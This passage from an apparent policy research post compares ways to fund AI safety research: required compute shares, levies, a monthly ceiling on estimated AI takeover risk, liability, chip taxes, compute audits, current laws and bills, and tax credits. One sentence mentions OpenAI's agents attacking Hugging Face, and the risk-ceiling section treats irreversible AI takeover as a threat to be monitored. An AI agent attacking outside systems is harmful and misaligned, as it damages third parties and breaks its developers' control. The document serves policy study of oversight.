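However, nobody has derived one third, or any other fraction, from evidence about what safety research achieves. ptd (2026), in *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, picks 25% because safety often takes 20% to 30% of a nuclear plant's capital costs, but the cost of a reactor's safety systems is very weak evidence of how much compute alignment needs. The share would apply once models scored 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of AI ability on which GPT-6 Astra scores 169, and would rise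 after that. That gives developers time to prepare, but Gan's model supports the opposite timing, with the largest safety share at the start of the dangerous period.

A fixed share requires developers to spend money on safety whether or not the spending achieves anything. A developer that found a cheap and reliable test for deception would have to spend the savings on something else. Developers might also struggle to hire enough people. At $500,000 each, $3.3 billion would pay for 6,700 researchers, while organisations working on AI safety employed only about 600 technical researchers in 2025. A large required share would have to be phased in or go mostly to compute.

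The think tank IFP would make the requirement conditional. The government would specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. A company that crossed a threshold would face incentives to move resources into safety research or into spreading useful applications. This would avoid imposing costs on companies whose work is fairly harmless, but it would only work if someone could measure the danger in time.

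### The AI Futures Project's compute shares

The most detailed proposal for a required share is *How to pace the US frontier*, which the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in August 2026 after about a week's work. It describes four options. The government could begin with a temporary pause, for example by requiring companies to use all their compute to serve customers. It could then set minimum compute shares or restrict which models companies use for AI research, and later move to a ceiling on risk.

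The compute shares would require a company to use at least 70% of its compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for "transparent" safety research, leaving at most 5% for capability research. The company would still earn revenue from its existing models, so the rule would be less costly than a pause.

A company could get around the customer share by selling model access to a friendly firm, having that firm generate training data, and then buying the data. The AI Futures Project would therefore ban companies from buying AI-generated data or training on their customers' data.

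A company would meet the safety share by publishing the results of everything it ran on that share of its compute, along with nearly all the code. A regulator then wouldn't have to decide whether each experiment was safety research. The company could still run capability experiments on this compute, but it would pay the full cost while its rivals got the results free. It could also donate the compute to safety nonprofits, which have far fewer chips.

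This cleverly avoids the problem of definition, but it could push companies away from the most useful work. A developer won't want to test a safety method on its best production code if it then has to publish that code. The AI Futures Project recognises this and would exempt code that reveals a model's architecture, with outside auditors deciding on other exemptions. It would start with a safety share of about 5%, which would do little harm even if companies spent all of it on capabilities, and raise the share to 25% once the rules worked. Auditors would also need to let companies keep some safety findings secret, such as a reliable way to get a model to help make a weapon.

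Under the third option, companies could use a model for AI research only once at least nine months had passed since it finished training. This wouldn't require safety spending, but it would give safety researchers more time with each generation of models before it helps to build the next. Amodei has proposed a shorter wait of 60 to 90 days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that such a wait, starting in January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months.

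In Lifland's model, Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait would cause a delay of about two weeks if the company kept to it throughout the takeoff period. The effect of Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay is only two or three days, because the company's other research continued in the meantime. Both figures are medians with wide uncertainty, and Lifland thinks the second is somewhat too low, but they suggest that the shorter measure could matter more.

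### A monthly ceiling on risk

For the long term, the AI Futures Project prefers a rule that directly limits the risk each company creates. Several outside assessors with employee-level access would estimate the chance that a company's work causes an irreversible AI takeover during a given period. The government would take a weighted average of their estimates and could require every company to stay below, for example, 1% a month. A company could meet the limit by the least costly means, such as better monitoring, a safer but less efficient type of model, or slower training.

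The 1% monthly limit comes from an example with three frontier companies, in which regulation lowers the total risk from 75% to about 40%. If all three stayed exactly at the limit for 18 months, the total risk would be about 42%. But if the rule stretched the dangerous period to 30 months, the total risk would be about 60%. A monthly limit would therefore have to fall as development slowed, or it would allow more total risk than intended.

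The group calls its own ceiling "enormously high", because American aviation rules allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. It also expects companies to pressure the assessors, and worries that a government could use subjective estimates to punish a company it disliked. Compute shares are much harder to abuse in this way because they apply equally to everyone.

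A risk ceiling may also do little for basic research, because a company that has to lower next month's risk will pay for monitors before a theory of how models generalise. Anyone who mainly wants more long-term safety research has a reason to prefer a required share or a levy.

Members of the group have since shifted their emphasis to capping capability research. Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that capping it at 15% of compute from January 2027 would delay an explosive acceleration in AI progress by a year. But a cap doesn't automatically move much of the freed compute to safety. In their hypothetical example of a company that is pacing, most of it goes to customers, whose share of compute rises by 32 percentage points, while the share for research that doesn't advance capabilities rises by only seven.

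### A $10 billion research budget under two rules

To compare a required share with a levy, suppose a developer spends $10 billion a year on research, including $600 million on safety. That 6% matches safety's share of Anthropic's research compute, although shares of compute and spending can differ a lot.

A 10% share rule would require $1 billion of safety research, $400 million more than before. The company would choose the projects and could keep the results to itself. It could also comply without doing anything new by relabelling $400 million of existing work as safety research, perhaps training that makes its models both more helpful and more honest.

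Under a 2% levy, the company would pay $200 million to an outside fund. That is only half as much extra money, but the company couldn't spend it on its own products. The payment would be more than five times the Alignment Project's total budget. But if the company responded by cutting its own safety research by $100 million, total safety spending would rise by only $100 million.

The company could also shrink the base for either rule. If it reclassified $2 billion of research as product development, the share rule would require $800 million instead of $1 billion, and the levy would fall to $160 million. Basing the definition of research on the company's published accounts would help, because investors and tax authorities also look at those.

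The table adds two other designs. An outcome rule requires a company to pass tests or take reasonable care, but lets the company work out how much to spend. Liability makes a company compensate people it harms, which gives it a reason to pay for prevention.

| Design | Who controls the safety money | How a company could game it |
|---|---|---|
| Required share | The company | Relabel existing work, or run big experiments of little value |
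| Levy | A public or independent fund | Shift research out of the taxed budget, or cut its own safety work |
| Required outcome | The company | Tune models to the tests, or choose lenient evaluators |
| Liability | The company, until a court awards damages | Put risky work in a subsidiary with few assets |

A share rule suits work that needs unreleased models, since outsiders can't do much of it, while a levy suits independent evaluation and research that no developer would fund. The two could work together if the law also gave the levy's grantees access to models. Without that access, grantees would have money but still couldn't study the newest systems.

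### Rules about results

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes an outcome rule. Developers would test their models, publish regular risk reports, hire at least one independent evaluator to review them, and protect their systems from theft. The government could block or deter dangerous releases, and companies that repeatedly broke the rules would face rising penalties linked to their global revenue. The rules would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations by companies that earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research.

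A developer that might have to withhold its next model has a strong reason to spend whatever it takes to pass, which could easily exceed what a modest share rule would require. OpenAI's recent spending shows that a company can accept large safety costs without a quota. In August 2026, the month after its agents' attack on Hugging Face became known, OpenAI said that new safety monitoring added about 20% compute overhead (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). This overhead doesn't fulfill the company's 2023 promise of 20%, because monitoring protects systems already running and doesn't necessarily produce research.

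The weakness of an outcome rule is that companies will pay for what the tests measure, even if the tests are poor. Anthropic also wants governments and industry to ensure that evaluators are funded. A levy could provide the money and would stop evaluators from depending on the companies they judge.

### Liability

Liability doesn't require anyone to set a budget, design a test or define safety research, but it works only if a company expects to pay for the harm it does. Suppose a $5 million safeguard would lower the chance of a $1 billion accident from 2% to 1%. The safeguard is worth buying because it would prevent $10 million of harm on average. But if victims could prove the company's fault in only one accident out of five, the company would save just $2 million on average and wouldn't buy it. The incentive is also weak for a disaster that would cost more than the company is worth.

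Amodei wants companies to remain liable when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with AI regulations. He also says, in a passage that Mowshowitz reprints, that liability alone is not enough. Mowshowitz agrees on both points.

Keeping liability alongside regulation seems right. A regulator will miss some dangers that a company knows about, and the threat of a lawsuit gives the company a reason to deal with them. But liability is a poor way to fund basic research, because no court will hold a developer responsible for failing to discover a theory of alignment.

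### What drug-review fees suggest

The United States already makes companies pay to have risky products evaluated. Since Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act in 1992, drug companies have paid the Food and Drug Administration to help cover the cost of reviewing new medicines. The fee for a full application was about $4.3 million in the 2025 fiscal year. The law sets the rules, so a company can't offer a larger fee to a friendlier reviewer.

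The fees helped speed up drug reviews. The US Government Accountability Office found in 2002 that the median approval time for standard new drugs had fallen from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 months in 2001. Because this is a comparison over time, other changes at the agency may explain part of the improvement, but the fees were mainly meant to pay for more reviewers.

The fees also came with deadlines, because companies wanted quicker decisions in return. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that drugs approved shortly before a deadline were more likely to be withdrawn later for safety reasons. The drugs may have differed in other ways, but the result is a good reason to be careful about tying an evaluator's income to speed. Congress also has to renew the fees every five years, and the agency negotiates with the industry before each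 renewal.

An AI levy could be compulsory, like drug-review fees, without the deadlines that come with them. A permanent levy would also give developers fewer chances to bargain over how strict their evaluators should be. Drug-review fees are a much weaker precedent for research grants, because they pay for reviews of particular products, not basic science.

### A tax on AI chips

A government could avoid arguments about research budgets by taxing chips. In his paper on AI risk, Jones asks whether a tax on GPUs, the chips that do most AI work, should fund safety research, as Gan notes. A few companies design most of these chips, so the tax would be fairly easy to collect. If half of the $50 billion OpenAI expected to spend on compute in 2026 went to chips, a 2% tax would raise $500 million from OpenAI's use alone.

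The tax would fall on every use of the chips, including medical research and safety experiments. A government could refund universities and nonprofits, but developers would then ask for refunds on their own safety work, and the government would again have to decide what counts as safety work. Companies could also rent chips abroad to avoid the tax. A tax on sales would miss the chips that Google designs for its own data centres, so it would be better to tax computing power wherever a company installs it.

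Higher chip prices would do little for safety by themselves. In the model by Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, either cheaper or more expensive compute can make AI development safer or more dangerous. A 10% tax would leave a developer with a fixed budget about 9% less compute. With the two sets of inputs used earlier in their model, odds of safety of 9 to 1 would rise to about 9.2 to 1 or fall to about 8.8 to 1. Nearly all the benefit would therefore have to come from how the government spent the revenue.

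Gan also cites a 2023 paper by Guerreiro and colleagues, which shows that taxes are not enough when developers disagree about how dangerous AI is. A developer that sees little danger may pay the tax and continue development.

### What auditors can see

Auditors can measure a company's total compute reasonably well by comparing its chips with its invoices, cloud contracts and electricity use. Gan points to research showing that cloud providers can tell whether a job trains a model or runs a finished one. It is much harder to tell whether a training job serves safety or capabilities, because both kinds of job use the same chips and often the same code.

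*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) divides an audit into two tasks, checking that the compute auditors can see does what the company claims and making sure there is no other compute they can't see. Even perfect logs are useless if the company runs its most important training in an undisclosed data centre. This problem affects nearly every rule for slowing AI development, including waiting periods and required safeguards.

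For the visible compute, Dean and Larsen would have companies publish their allocation about every two weeks. Each report would describe perhaps 30 projects labelled as outside capability research, chosen at random in proportion to the compute they used. If a tenth of the compute under that label went to capability research, a sample of 30 would include at least one mislabelled project 96% of the time. If only 2% did, the chance would fall to about 45%. With regular sampling, an auditor who could recognise mislabelled projects would catch a large fraud quickly and a small one eventually.

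The definition matters at least as much as the sampling. Dean and Larsen count any work that improves capabilities as capability work, even if it also improves safety. A company judged by that rule has a reason to describe its research as pure safety. A required safety share gives it the same reason, so auditors should expect errors that overstate safety work.

Small requirements would also be harder to enforce than large ones. If the estimated error of about 6% is in percentage points of total compute, a company that reported a 10% safety share might really have only 4%.

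Besides checking logs, embedded evaluators could read the code behind a sample of jobs, ask researchers what an experiment was for, and see whether a safety team was working with the company's oldest chips. They could also count how often managers refused the team's requests for compute, which would have exposed the shortage on OpenAI's Superalignment team within months.

The companies have started to let such evaluators in, but on different terms. Anthropic says its embedded evaluators will monitor measures such as its compute allocation. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as evaluators. They will assess alignment, safeguards and monitoring, so it isn't clear that they will check how OpenAI divides its compute. METR had begun to examine Anthropic's division between safety and capabilities when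 the company stopped the check, so a required share would need auditors with a legal right to finish their work.

### Laws and bills in December 2026

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, places its main duties on companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, report on new models when they release them, and tell the state about serious safety incidents. The law also protects whistleblowers, but it doesn't require companies to spend a specific amount on safety.

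The EU AI Act goes further, requiring developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. These duties cost money, but the Act doesn't require developers to devote a set share of their spending to safety either.

The EU's penalties give companies a much stronger reason to spend on safety than SB 53's do. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, which is trivial next to the $400 million of extra safety research in the example above. The EU can fine a model developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $65 billion in revenue, Anthropic's annualised figure in July, the maximum would be nearly $2 billion.

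SB 53 could still help with measurement. Dean and Larsen suggest that companies include their compute reports in the frameworks the law already requires, so that a false report would carry some legal risk. They would later move the reports into financial disclosures, where penalties for misleading people are more serious.

Congress has not passed a comparable law. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, describes the three main proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place.

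Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model, so it comes closest to the outcome rule that Anthropic wants. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

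Transformer doesn't mention a minimum safety budget or a levy in any of the three. If Congress later required a share of spending to go to safety, the evaluators in the SAFE AI Act could check it. But most of the bill's measures would take 18 months to start, so even if Congress passed it in January 2027, they wouldn't begin until the middle of 2028.

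## Tax incentives for safety research

None of the main bills in Congress would make developers spend a set amount on safety. A government could instead pay part of the cost by cutting taxes for companies that do safety research. In 2018, 80% of the mostly rich countries in the OECD gave extra tax relief for research in general, up from 40% in 2000, according to *Do Tax Incentives for Research Increase Firm Innovation?* (Dechezleprêtre, Einiö and colleagues, 2022). A credit for AI safety research alone would be new. It could raise safety spending without much bureaucracy, but companies could also claim it for work they had already planned, or for capability research that they label as safety research.

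### Credits, deductions and cash

A deduction lowers a company's taxable profit, while a credit lowers the tax itself. At the US corporate rate of 21%, an extra $10 million deduction saves a company $2.1 million, and a $10 million credit saves it $10 million.

Neither a deduction nor a nonrefundable credit helps much in a year when the company has no taxable profit, although it can usually carry the benefit forward. With a refundable credit, the government pays the company in cash for any part of the credit it can't use against its tax bill. The table shows what each kind of relief is worth this year to a company that spends $100 million on qualifying research.

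| Relief | Company with a large tax bill | Company with no taxable profit |
|---|---|---|
| Extra deduction of 50% of the cost | $10.5 million | Nothing yet |
| Ordinary 20% credit | $20 million | Nothing yet |
| Refundable 20% credit | $20 million | $20 million in cash |

Young AI companies often spend heavily on research for years before they make a profit. A tax saving they can use only once they are profitable does little to help a safety start-up that might run out of money within a year.

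### American and British rules

Compute Law Blog's *Research and development tax rules for AI companies* puts the US federal research credit at up to 20% of qualifying spending above a base amount, or 14% under a simplified method. Since July 2025, companies have also been able to deduct domestic research costs immediately instead of over five years. Small start-ups can use the credit against payroll taxes, which they owe even if they make no profit.

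These rules don't favour safety over capability research. A developer can claim the tax credit for an engineer who makes a model faster and for another who tests it for deception. But most of the benefit goes to capability research because companies do much more of it. If a developer divided its research costs as Anthropic divided its research compute in July, about 6% of its credit would support safety.

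Some of the credit's rules may put safety research at a slight disadvantage. Software for internal use has to pass a stricter test to qualify, which could affect a monitor that a developer builds only to watch its own agents. The credit also excludes social science, which probably rules out most research on AI governance.

Britain's rules are similarly neutral. Under a scheme introduced in April 2024, most companies can claim a credit of 20% of their qualifying costs, and those with no tax to pay can generally receive it in cash. The credit is taxable, so it is worth about 15% of those costs to a company that pays the main 25% rate. Loss-making small and medium-sized companies that devote at least 30% of their spending to research can get more. Cloud computing and pure mathematics qualify, which could help a company working on alignment theory.

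### Proposals for a safety credit

The most specific American proposal is the *AI Security Tax Incentive* (2025) from Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group. It suggests a 25% credit for research on AI security and responsible development. A company would have to spend more on this research than it did the year before, publish its findings (with redactions where necessary) and maintain a public policy on how it manages risk as its models improve. The Treasury and the Internal Revenue Service would run the credit, which would expire after ten years.

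In March 2025 the group began pressing Republicans to include the credit in that year's budget package, according to Axios' *Tech advocates push AI tax incentive in reconciliation* (2025). Congress left the credit out but restored the immediate deduction, which helps capability research as much as safety research.

American Action Forum's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy Tracker* listed no bill for an AI safety research tax credit as of July 2026, and none seems to have appeared since. The nearest proposals would subsidise training for workers. Representative Josh Gottheimer's bill would give employers a 30% credit for teaching staff about AI, up to $2,500 per employee a year, and Representative Ted Lieu's includes a 50% credit for cybersecurity training.

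The advocacy group's plan also has a serious design problem: a company must spend more on safety research than it did the year before to qualify, but the credit then covers all of that spending. In *AI Security Tax Incentives*, Iskandar Haykel gives the example of a hypothetical developer that spends $40 million on qualifying research and receives 25% of the whole amount. If the developer had spent $39.9 million the year before, it would get $10 million for adding $100,000 of research. A developer that spent $60 million on a one-off project would lose the whole credit the next year unless it spent even more. Companies would therefore do best to raise their safety budgets a little each year and avoid large temporary projects.

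Haykel's example also treats the $10 million as tax-exempt income. At a 21% tax rate, that exemption would save the developer only $2.1 million, about 5% of its research costs instead of 25%. Legislators would have to choose between the two versions. For developers that are losing money, Haykel suggests making the credit refundable or letting them sell it to another company.

Law professors Eyal-Cohen and Arbel go further in *Racing to Safety* (2026). They propose combining a safety research credit with incentives for consumers to buy secure AI products, and taking tax benefits back from unsafe developers to fund public safety work. Their best argument is that even a government that opposes slowing AI could accept a credit, because it can make safety research profitable without making capability research unprofitable.

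### What happened when Britain widened its tax relief

The best evidence that tax relief increases research comes from Britain's older scheme. In 2008 the government raised the size limits on its more generous relief for small and medium-sized companies, doubling the asset limit from €43 million to €86 million.

Dechezleprêtre and his co-authors studied 5,744 companies with assets between €61 million and €111 million in 2007, comparing those just below the new asset limit with those just above it. They found no sign that companies had kept their 2007 assets down to qualify. The two groups were otherwise similar, so a gap that opened after the change was probably due to the tax relief.

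From 2009 to 2011, companies just below the limit spent about £63,000 a year more on research than those just above it, a large difference given that the average before the change was about £74,000. Patenting rose by about 76% of its earlier average, and the effect lasted up to seven years. The companies are unlikely to have just relabelled existing spending, because they didn't need patents to claim the relief and the extra patents were no worse than the others.

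The response was strongest in industries where companies tend to be short of cash, and Dechezleprêtre and colleagues warn against applying the result to large firms. They calculate that relief for large companies produced about £1.90 of research for each £1 it cost the government, but they didn't measure how those companies responded. Instead, they assumed that research rises by 1.4% when its cost falls by 1%, which is the bottom of the range they estimated for smaller companies. Anthropic, which has just listed on the stock market, might respond even less.

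The relief also increased research mainly at companies that already did some. If a safety credit worked the same way, it would do more to enlarge existing safety teams than to create new ones.

### Relabelling in China

Companies have a stronger reason to relabel their spending when a tax rule rewards one category. In *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021) studied a programme that cut the corporate tax rate from 25% to 15% for certain high-technology companies. To qualify, a company had to spend a minimum share of its sales on research, which ranged from 3% to 6% depending on its size.

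Companies reported more research spending, but part of the increase was administrative costs relabelled as research. Chen and colleagues used a model of how companies choose their real and reported spending to estimate that relabelling made up 24.2% of all reported research spending. The estimate depends partly on the model's assumptions, because nobody inspected every company's accounts. Dechezleprêtre and his co-authors put relabelling at about 30% of the increase in the Chinese study.

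Relabelling could easily be worse with an AI safety credit. A tax inspector can usually tell an office manager's salary from a chemist's, but safety and capability research are much harder to tell apart. Patent counts helped show that Britain's extra research was real, but there is no comparable count for safety research.

Chen and colleagues also found that where relabelling is common, a spending threshold works better than an ordinary credit. One likely reason is that a company earns credit on every dollar it relabels, but gains nothing by relabelling more once it has passed a threshold. However, companies far below the threshold have little reason to try to reach it, and those just below it have a very strong reason to relabel other spending.

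### What a public dollar might buy

Suppose a developer spends $100 million a year on safety research, and the government introduces a 20% tax credit on all of it. If the developer raises its spending to $130 million, the credit costs $26 million and yields $30 million of extra research, or about $1.15 for each public dollar. If a quarter of the increase is relabelled capability work, the extra safety research falls to $22.5 million, or about $0.87 for each public dollar.

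The 30% response is an assumption. It is close to what Dechezleprêtre et al.'s figure of 1.4 implies for a 20% fall in cost, but nobody has measured how AI developers respond to a safety credit. If spending rose by only 10%, the credit would cost $22 million and add $10 million of research, or about $0.45 per dollar of credit, even with no relabelling.

A $26 million grant to outside researchers with no other funding would buy $26 million of research. In the first example, the credit buys more research only if companies relabel less than about 13% of the increase. But the developer may do more useful work with the money because it can study unreleased models.

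Paying the credit only on the increase in spending would be much cheaper. A 20% credit on the extra $30 million would cost $6 million, so each public dollar would buy $5 of research, or $3.75 if a quarter of the increase were relabelled work. But the government can't know how much the developer would have spent anyway. AI budgets are growing so quickly that last year's spending is a poor guide, and if the developer had already planned to spend $130 million, the credit would buy no extra research.

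Using last year's spending as the base also weakens the incentive. An extra $1 million this year would earn the developer a $200,000 credit, but it would raise next year's base by $1 million and could reduce next year's credit by the same $200,000. A base that stays fixed for several years avoids this problem, although it would work poorly for new companies.

### The case for and against a credit

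Once the rules exist, a company can count on a tax credit without applying for a grant, and no official has to pick projects. This is useful in a field where experts disagree about which research is promising and only a few dozen people make grants. The money also reaches researchers who already have access to frontier models. AI Frontiers' *Catalytic Regulation* argues more generally for rewarding companies that make AI safer, at a time when new mandates are hard to pass.

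However, a credit leaves the company paying most of the cost, so it will still prefer research that helps its own products. In the earlier example of a $10 million technique that saves each developer $4 million, a 20% credit lowers the cost to $8 million, which is still twice what any one developer would gain. The credit would have to exceed 60% before a developer had a financial reason to do the work alone. Public grants work better for basic research that everyone can use.

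A credit could also pay large sums for work that is already under way. Anthropic's safety compute probably costs between $570 million and $1.5 billion a year, so a 25% credit on all of it would be worth roughly $140 million to $375 million. In a year of rapid growth, the company could easily meet the condition of spending more than before. It could then use the money for anything, including capability research.

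A nonrefundable tax credit would benefit profitable incumbents most. Nonprofits such as Redwood Research would get nothing from it because they generally pay no income tax. They could benefit from a refundable credit if the law included them, but the credit would then work much like a grant programme run by the tax office.

Another objection is that corporate tax rules should stay neutral across sectors and technologies, as the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, argues in *Bad Taxes Would Slow AI Innovation* (2026). It was opposing special taxes on AI, and it accepts targeted incentives for training workers, so it might accept some exceptions. Safety research has a fairly good claim to one, since much of its benefit goes to people outside the company that pays for it.

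### The orphan drug credit

Eyal-Cohen and Arbel's proposal draws on the US orphan drug tax credit, according to a review on TaxProf Blog. Congress created the credit in 1983 because companies had little reason to develop medicines for rare diseases. It originally covered half the cost of clinical trials and has covered a quarter since 2018.

A disease usually counts as rare if it affects fewer than 200,000 people in the United States. The Food and Drug Administration must designate a drug as a treatment for such a disease before the company's trial costs qualify for the tax credit. A specialist agency therefore decides what the drug is for, and the tax authority only has to check the costs.

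Eligibility for the orphan drug credit depends largely on how many patients have a disease, and AI safety has no test that simple. The orphan drug law also gives a successful company seven years of exclusive sales, so the number of new treatments doesn't show how much the credit achieved by itself. A company that had to publish its safety findings would have no comparable reward. The precedent is therefore more useful as a model for administering a credit than as evidence that one would work.

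### Definitions and audits that would help

A tax credit for safety research should cover a short list of activities. Americans for Responsible Innovation lists eight areas, including data privacy and "effective human-AI interaction paradigms". The latter could describe much of the work of designing a chatbot. A narrower list might include testing for dangerous capabilities, detecting deception, interpretability and protecting model weights. The credit should exclude the everyday cost of running monitors and filters, since that work isn't research, even if it may be worth paying for.

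Projects that improve both safety and the product need a separate rule. Excluding them would be simplest but would discourage some valuable work, including better alignment training. A company could instead test a model before and after applying a new method, and claim a smaller share of the cost if the method also made the model substantially more capable.

Arbel (2025), in *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future*, suggests that the IRS could use its experience with ordinary research claims, require detailed safety documentation and draw on industry benchmarks. The documentation would help, but benchmarks need care because many safety scores rise with general capability. Because the IRS has no particular expertise in alignment, a technical body such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation could approve large projects in advance, as the Food and Drug Administration does for orphan drugs,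 although this would make the credit somewhat slower.

Auditors could randomly check projects claimed as safety research. Companies should also report their total research spending alongside their safety spending. If safety research rises by $30 million while other research falls by the same amount, and the same people keep doing the same work, the company has probably just relabeled existing work. Publishing the findings would let outside researchers spot weak claims that a tax inspector would miss.

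Ten years is too long to leave the definition of qualifying research unchanged. A review every two or three years would let Congress add new kinds of safety research and drop those that companies have begun to fund without the incentive.
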